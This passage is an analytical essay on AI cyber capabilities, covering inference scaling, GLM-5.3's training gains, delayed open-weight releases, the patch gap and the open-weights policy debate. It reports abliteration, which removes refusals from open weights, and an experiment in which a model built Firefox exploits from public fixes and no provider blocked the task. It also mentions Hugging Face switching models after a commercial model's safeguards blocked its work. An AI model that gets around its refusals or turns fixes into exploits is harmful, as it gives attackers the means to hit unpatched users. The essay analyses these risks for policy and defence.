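A developer can also get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports experiments, run with Irregular, in which models had up to 50 million tokens or 1,000 turns per attempt, far more than most tests allow. The models summarised their earlier work so that it would fit in the context. On AISI's tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points.

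AISI illustrates why this matters with the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, and each doubling adds a little over five percentage points. At the same rate, another five points would take a further 50 million tokens, and the five after that a further 100 million. In the actual tests, about 8% of the tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. The average run at that limit cost about $10, which a serious attacker could easily afford.

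The logarithmic rule comes from separate tasks, and results from whole networks are less uniform. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports AISI's tests of five models on The Last Ones with up to 100 million tokens. Three were still improving noticeably at the limit, but two had levelled off, so performance on the ranges can plateau. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest model, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high average. On 71 capture-the-flag tasks, however, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million tokens.

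Newer models did better with the same token budgets. On the capture-the-flag tasks, they solved a larger share of the hard problems, succeeded more consistently on those they could solve, and used fewer tokens. The progress between generations therefore did not come only from using more tokens at inference. Newer models also gained more from extra tokens, so tests with small budgets underestimate the best models most.

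A larger budget helps only if the model keeps using it. Kang and colleagues kept one model from stopping early and managed its notes better. These changes raised its score on the easier half of ExploitBench by about the same proportion as Z.ai's score on the whole test rose from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3.

### Which kind of scale GLM-5.3 bears on

The scale behind these jumps could be the size and pre-training of the base model, the amount of post-training, or the computing used when someone runs the model. GLM-5.3 is evidence about post-training, because Z.ai did not change the base model and extra working time explains little of the improvement over GLM-5.2. Giving GLM-5.2 six hours on ExploitGym instead of two let it complete only ten more tasks. If each further tripling added another ten, it would need more than 4,000 times the original two hours to match what GLM-5.3 completed in two. That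 extrapolation is too long to be reliable, but extra time is clearly a poor substitute for what Z.ai changed in training.

GLM-5.3's base model has about 743 billion parameters, so its results do not show that a small base model would have been enough. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 320 billion parameters, also built an exploit from known flaws, so some attacks do not require the full size. The evidence on smaller models is mostly about reproducing flaws and solving puzzles. Long exploit chains may still need a large base model, and post-training may only bring out what such a model has the capacity to learn.

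Reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect the two to interact, because a model learns nothing from a task it always fails. With 32 attempts at a task, a model that succeeds once in 1,000 tries has about a 3% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance is 28% for a model that succeeds once in 100 tries, and 81% for one that succeeds once in 20. A better base model would succeed often enough to learn earlier in training. Each success then makes the next more likely, so progress could speed up suddenly without any new planning ability. Rewards for partial progress, such as those in *Mastermind*, let a model start learning sooner, though poorly chosen milestones may teach it to complete only the easy ones.

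We also can't tell from GLM-5.3 which part of the post-training mattered, because Z.ai increased the number and variety of tasks, used more compute and added security tasks all at the same time.

The missing experiment would vary model size and the type of training task separately. A developer could take a small and a large base model from the same family and train four copies of each: one on more of the old tasks, one with new long coding tasks, one with new security tasks, and one with both. All eight copies would get the same amount of training. The developer would test checkpoints during training and record partial progress.

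If the coding tasks alone improved exploit building in both sizes of model, coding skill would carry over without a very large base model. If they helped only the large model, the base model's size would matter. If success on single steps rose steadily across checkpoints while completion of whole chains rose sharply, that would favour the explanation that gains at each step multiply across a chain. A simultaneous jump in partial progress on coding and security tests would favour a new planning ability. To test the loophole explanation, the developer would need to train two more copies on identical tasks, repairing the flaws in the checkers for only one of them.

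Eight runs at the scale of GLM-5.3 would be expensive, but only four need the large model, and Z.ai has already done most of the work for two of those. GLM-5.3 is the large model trained on both kinds of new task, and GLM-5.2 could serve as the comparison after further training on its old tasks alone. Two more large runs, one with the coding tasks and one with the security tasks, would be enough to test carry-over at full size.

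## What delaying open weights achieves

Z.ai withheld only the weights of GLM-5.3, the one part of a release that a developer can't take back. With an API, a developer keeps control of the model and can correct mistakes later. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that publishing weights permanently removes this option. That loss of control also makes open weights useful, because organisations can run the model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it not to change.

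Users can also remove the safeguards, commonly through abliteration, which alters the weights so that the model stops refusing requests. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the AI security company Mindgard, says that every open-weight model has an abliterated version. A search for that term on Hugging Face returns more than 8,000 models, though many are probably variants of the same few originals.

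To judge the risk of publishing weights, a developer therefore needs to know what its model can do once someone has removed the refusals and trained it further. How often the model refuses is little help in judging that risk. OpenAI tried to measure what gpt-oss could do after such changes before it released the model.

### How developers have released their weights

OpenAI postponed gpt-oss in July 2025 to run more safety tests and released it in August. Z.ai gave a similar reason for holding back GLM-5.3's weights. Other developers have also launched a model first and published its weights later, without giving a safety reason.

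| Model | First release | Weights | Safety reason given for waiting | Published cyber tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | August 2025 | More safety tests | OpenAI's own |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | About April 2026 | By July 2026 | None known | AISI, July 2026 |
| GLM-5.2 | By 16 June 2026 | 16 June 2026 | None known | None by Z.ai at launch; CAISI and AISI, July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | Planned for the end of July 2026 | None known | CAISI and AISI jointly, July 2026 |
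| GLM-5.3 | 14 August 2026 | About 28 August 2026 | Safety evaluation and stronger safeguards | Z.ai's own at launch; CAISI, September 2026 |

Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, planned to wait about two weeks before releasing the model's weights, as Z.ai later did, but Moonshot had no known safety reason for waiting. It is therefore hard to infer a delay's purpose from its length. Whatever its reason for waiting, a developer also benefits commercially, because for those two weeks no other company can sell access to its model.

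Published tests are a better sign of care, and Z.ai's reporting of them improved. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) notes that the company reported no cyber benchmarks for that model. CAISI ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.2 itself and measured a score of 21.4%. Five weeks later, Z.ai published a score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 alongside GLM-5.3's results. The two scores are close, which suggests that Z.ai did not understate the older model's score to exaggerate the improvement.

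The choice of test matters too. DeepSeek V4 Pro was almost level with Mythos 5 on CyberGym in Z.ai's August comparison, but on AISI's simulated company network it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not a leading cyber model even at release. Z.ai may have tested a later version of V4 Pro, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. A developer who looked only at CyberGym could delay releasing a model that poses little danger of a complete attack, or fail to notice when a successor becomes much better at the later stages of an attack.

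### What two weeks can buy

A delay gives the developer time to test, but testing helps only if the results can change what the developer does. The delay's value is roughly the chance that tests reveal a reason to withhold the weights, multiplied by the harm that withholding them would prevent. If no test result could have changed Z.ai's release date, testing could at most have led to better refusal training, which users can remove.

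A delay can also give defenders more time to prepare. AISI estimated how much time they already have between a skill appearing in closed models and appearing in open ones. It gave the models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each, and looked for older closed models with similar results. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

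On the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. AISI also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a particular security skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

Z.ai's two-week delay adds between 7% and 11% to a lead of four to seven months over open models. AISI had measured a lead of six to ten months over open models released between January and September 2025, so the lead had shrunk by two to three months. The delay restored less than a quarter of that loss, and only for one model.

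Epoch AI finds that open models have also trailed closed ones in general capability, by an average of four months since January 2026. A lag in both is expected if cyber skill mostly develops along with general skill. AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after Anthropic announced that model.

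Attackers may also pay less once a skill reaches open models. AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2 on tasks that both models always solved. For Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the figures were $12.50 and $0.28. These estimates use the developers' advertised prices, so someone who runs the weights on rented machines might pay more or less.

Delaying open weights gives defenders a head start only if they can use the model while attackers can't. During Z.ai's delay, attackers could buy access to GLM-5.3 just as defenders could, so the delay mainly held back attackers whom Z.ai's safeguards blocked or who did not want Z.ai to see what they were doing. Anthropic came closer to excluding attackers with Project Glasswing. According to Fasano and colleagues, its chosen partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities.

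A third possible benefit is time to fix the flaws the model has already found. My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that only 53 of Z.ai's 2,436 findings were public at launch, and the rest were under embargo while the company notified the affected projects. Z.ai and the maintainers would have had to clear about 170 findings a day to make the other 2,383 public within two weeks.

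Maintainers may already have fixed some of the embargoed flaws, but Anthropic's experience suggests that fixes take months. Almost seven months after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic knew of fixes for only about one in eight of the flaws it had disclosed. Anyone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it on the same projects has a fair chance of finding some of the same flaws. If Z.ai had wanted the fixes to come first, it could have waited until maintainers had fixed, say, 80% of the critical flaws, instead of setting a date.

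### The patch gap

Fixing a flaw in an open-source project also creates a risk, because anyone can read the fix before users have installed it. A skilled attacker can work out the flaw from the fix and attack users who don't have the update yet. The period between a fix's release and its installation is called the patch gap.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI experiment that tested whether GLM-5.3 could do this with Firefox. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated attacker with limited resources, who knew only what was public when Mozilla released each version of the browser. They gave the model up to 48 hours in an offline environment. To succeed, it had to build a web page that read a file from a visitor's computer without the visitor clicking on anything.

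GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest attempt took 12 hours. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although the team spent around $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation is complete. The team spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work as a whole, including early tests and building a realistic environment. A real attacker would need to repeat only some of this work, but that still makes the experiment less representative of an unsophisticated attacker.

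The attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw. The team reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in the version released on 27 October. So besides reading a fix and turning it into an attack, the model had to combine several stages and recover when an approach failed, as in the exploit chains that Z.ai described.

Closed models could do similar work earlier. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* reports that Mythos Preview built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes, and 8 complete exploit chains from 21 fixes to the Windows kernel, whose source code is not public. These results are per fix, while Ament and colleagues count success per version of Firefox, and an attacker needs only one usable fix in each version. If a version contained five fixes, each with an independent 8-in-18 chance of yielding an exploit, the attacker would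 have about a 95% chance of getting at least one.

Delaying GLM-5.3's weights longer would not have closed the patch gap, because a new gap opens whenever a project publishes another fix. A longer delay could have helped with the second Firefox flaw if someone had used the time to find and repair it. Delays are therefore more useful for fixing a backlog of old flaws than for addressing a weakness that recurs every week.

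Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed no more than two days. Software makers have to address this gap themselves. Ament and colleagues recommend that they keep security fixes private until they can deliver them, and get finished fixes to users faster.

Their experiment also showed a limit of releasing a model through an API. The researchers told the model that the task was a security exercise, and no provider they used, including Z.ai, blocked the task. Keeping the weights private would not have prevented this use, though a provider would have had records to examine after an attack.

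One developer's delay also loses much of its value when another developer publishes a comparable model. Ament and colleagues expected the weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, and early benchmark results suggested it might be stronger than GLM-5.3 at this kind of work. If so, a longer delay by Z.ai alone could have gained at most about ten more weeks.

### The dispute over open weights

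The public dispute began before GLM-5.3 and was mostly about bans. On 20 July 2026, the press reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. On 24 July, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta released an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*. CBS News later counted more than 70 signatories, and the total had passed 270 by 3 August.

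The strongest security argument in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter Microsoft published, is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect and rehearse attacks. The signatories also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure, since these models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in supports the first argument. The company used GLM-5.2, an open model, after a commercial model's safeguards had blocked the work. The commercial model was probably Claude Fable 5, according to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*. Without an open model, Hugging Face might have had to wait mid-investigation for a provider to lift the block.

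The signatories accept that open weights have "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They want protections to address "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a product that its maker can withdraw, but with open weights, the harm may be demonstrated after it is too late to withdraw the model. A short delay for testing would fit the letter well, because the signatories oppose prohibition and premature restrictions and support rigorous evaluation.

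Anthropic did not sign the letter. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He agreed with the letter about competition and customers' control over their models, but disagreed that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought it at least as likely to help attackers more.

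Amodei's example came from biology, where an attacker might produce a virus quickly while a vaccine takes years. The comparison with software is imperfect, because a programmer can often fix a flaw in hours and send the fix to millions of machines. The patch gap is a better argument for his position in cybersecurity, because an attacker can start as soon as a fix is public, while defenders still have to deliver it to everyone.

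He proposed mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. He also wanted tighter controls on chip sales to China and action against industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another company's model. If these measures worked, they would slow the development of Chinese open models and leave them further behind.

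Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, issued his warning about GLM-5.3 three weeks after Amodei's reply. In the same post, according to *OpenAI призналась* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, he wrote that the Hugging Face break-in had shown that OpenAI had underestimated its own models' cyber capabilities. If OpenAI could make that mistake with models it ran itself, another developer could easily make it before publishing weights.

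Brockman also reported that an OpenAI tool had found 13 security problems with his website in 15 minutes, and that fixing them automatically took about another hour. This is the best argument for even a short delay, because the owner of a small website could fix many such problems in two weeks. A hospital with old equipment and software from dozens of suppliers would probably need far longer.

Both sides have commercial interests. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones, and that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, see a risk of regulatory capture. Nvidia and Dell sell hardware that people use to run open models, and Tom's Hardware notes that none of the letter's first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI and Google,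 which do, signed later. OpenAI signed before its president warned about a particular open model, but the two positions are compatible, since a company can oppose a general ban and still think that one release is dangerous.

By autumn, the debate had shifted to what had happened since GLM-5.3's release. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. GLM-5.3 had reached Mythos Preview's level, its weights had been public for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected existing problems to accelerate and cause more incidents, but he did not expect a sudden change in risk.

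A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert (2026), whose newsletter had signed the July letter, addressed it in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stood by his argument but admitted that he was nervous about it and was not a cybersecurity expert. He also doubted that "fine" was the right word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software.

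Lambert also argued that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox exploit, for example, does nothing until somebody visits the attacker's page. In its study of published fixes, Anthropic agrees that attackers must also find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection, but adds that writing the exploit has historically been the hardest step because few people had the skills. Removing that bottleneck can increase the number of attacks even if the other steps stay just as hard.

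The number of October disclosures is hard to interpret. It rises when defenders use AI to find and report more flaws, as the letter's signatories hope, but it would also rise if attackers were finding more flaws and defenders were discovering those flaws during investigations. Telling these causes apart requires knowing how many of the flaws attackers had used before disclosure.

### What connects real attacks to open models

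Lambert's argument depends on whether open models have contributed to real attacks, and there is little direct evidence that they have. In June, Axios reported that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get GLM-5.2 to help them. But Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint said that many of the AI-generated exploits and malicious programs researchers had found in use were not very good, and that most criminals still lacked the skill to use AI to attack on a much larger scale. The forum discussions are evidence of interest in open models, but they don't prove that one of these models made a particular break-in possible, and they predate GLM-5.3.

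The July attack on Hugging Face is much better documented because it involved OpenAI's own agents, and OpenAI had records of what they did. Anthropic could likewise ban accounts that used Claude in ways that might support biological weapons development, CBS News reports, because it could see the misuse. No company has such records when a criminal runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine, so the better documentation of the July attack does not show that closed models are more dangerous.

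A lack of traced attacks would be weak evidence of safety. If investigators could identify the model behind one in ten attacks that use open weights, there would still be about a 35% chance that they had traced none after ten such attacks. Machines that police seize could provide better evidence, particularly if they contain both the model's files and records of what it did.

### Alternatives to a delay

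A developer could try to keep dangerous skills out of the weights by filtering the training data. This may be harder in cybersecurity than in biology, because building exploits overlaps so much with ordinary programming. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 5 without cyber tasks, with mixed results. The model built far fewer exploits than Mythos 5 but found flaws almost as often.

Filtering might make an open model less useful to an attacker who downloads it and doesn't train it further, but a capable group could add the missing training, since even a team of seven has improved open models this way. Amodei mentions modular training, which Anthropic and the company AE Studio have researched, as another promising approach. Its aim is presumably to confine a dangerous skill to one part of the model so that the developer can leave that part out.

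Alternatively, a developer could publish a weaker model and keep the strongest on its own machines. Z.ai could have released GLM-5.3-Flash and offered the full GLM-5.3 only through its API. Its plan to reserve the most sensitive functions for verified users would then have kept working. This would have reduced the risk but not removed it, because Flash could still build an exploit from known flaws.

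Z.ai could also publish each model's weights when it launches the successor. GLM-5.3 followed GLM-5.2 by about two months, so at that pace the delay would be roughly four times as long as the one Z.ai chose. Z.ai would keep its newest model exclusive for longer, but defenders who can't send their code to an outside company would also have to wait longer to use it.

A delay could let governments test models before developers publish the weights. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 appeared 20 days after the weights were due. Its report on GLM-5.2 is dated 22 days after that model's release, but includes a stock-market value from nine days after that date. A delay of about a month would probably have been enough for similar tests, if CAISI had been able to start on launch day.

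Such a test can also reassure people. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Kimi K3 completed no exploits when CAISI and AISI ran ExploitBench, while the most capable closed models completed an average of 20 with their safeguards off. That result would have given Moonshot a good argument for publishing on schedule, but governments would still have to decide what score should stop a release.

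Access to a model would be harder to arrange before its weights are released. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading the weights and running them on its own servers. Before a release, Z.ai would have to give an American government agency either the unpublished model or API access without the usual safeguards. Amodei acknowledges that mandatory testing would have to be global and would need China's cooperation. ExploitBench is public, so a Chinese institute could run it and publish the results while the weights stayed in China.
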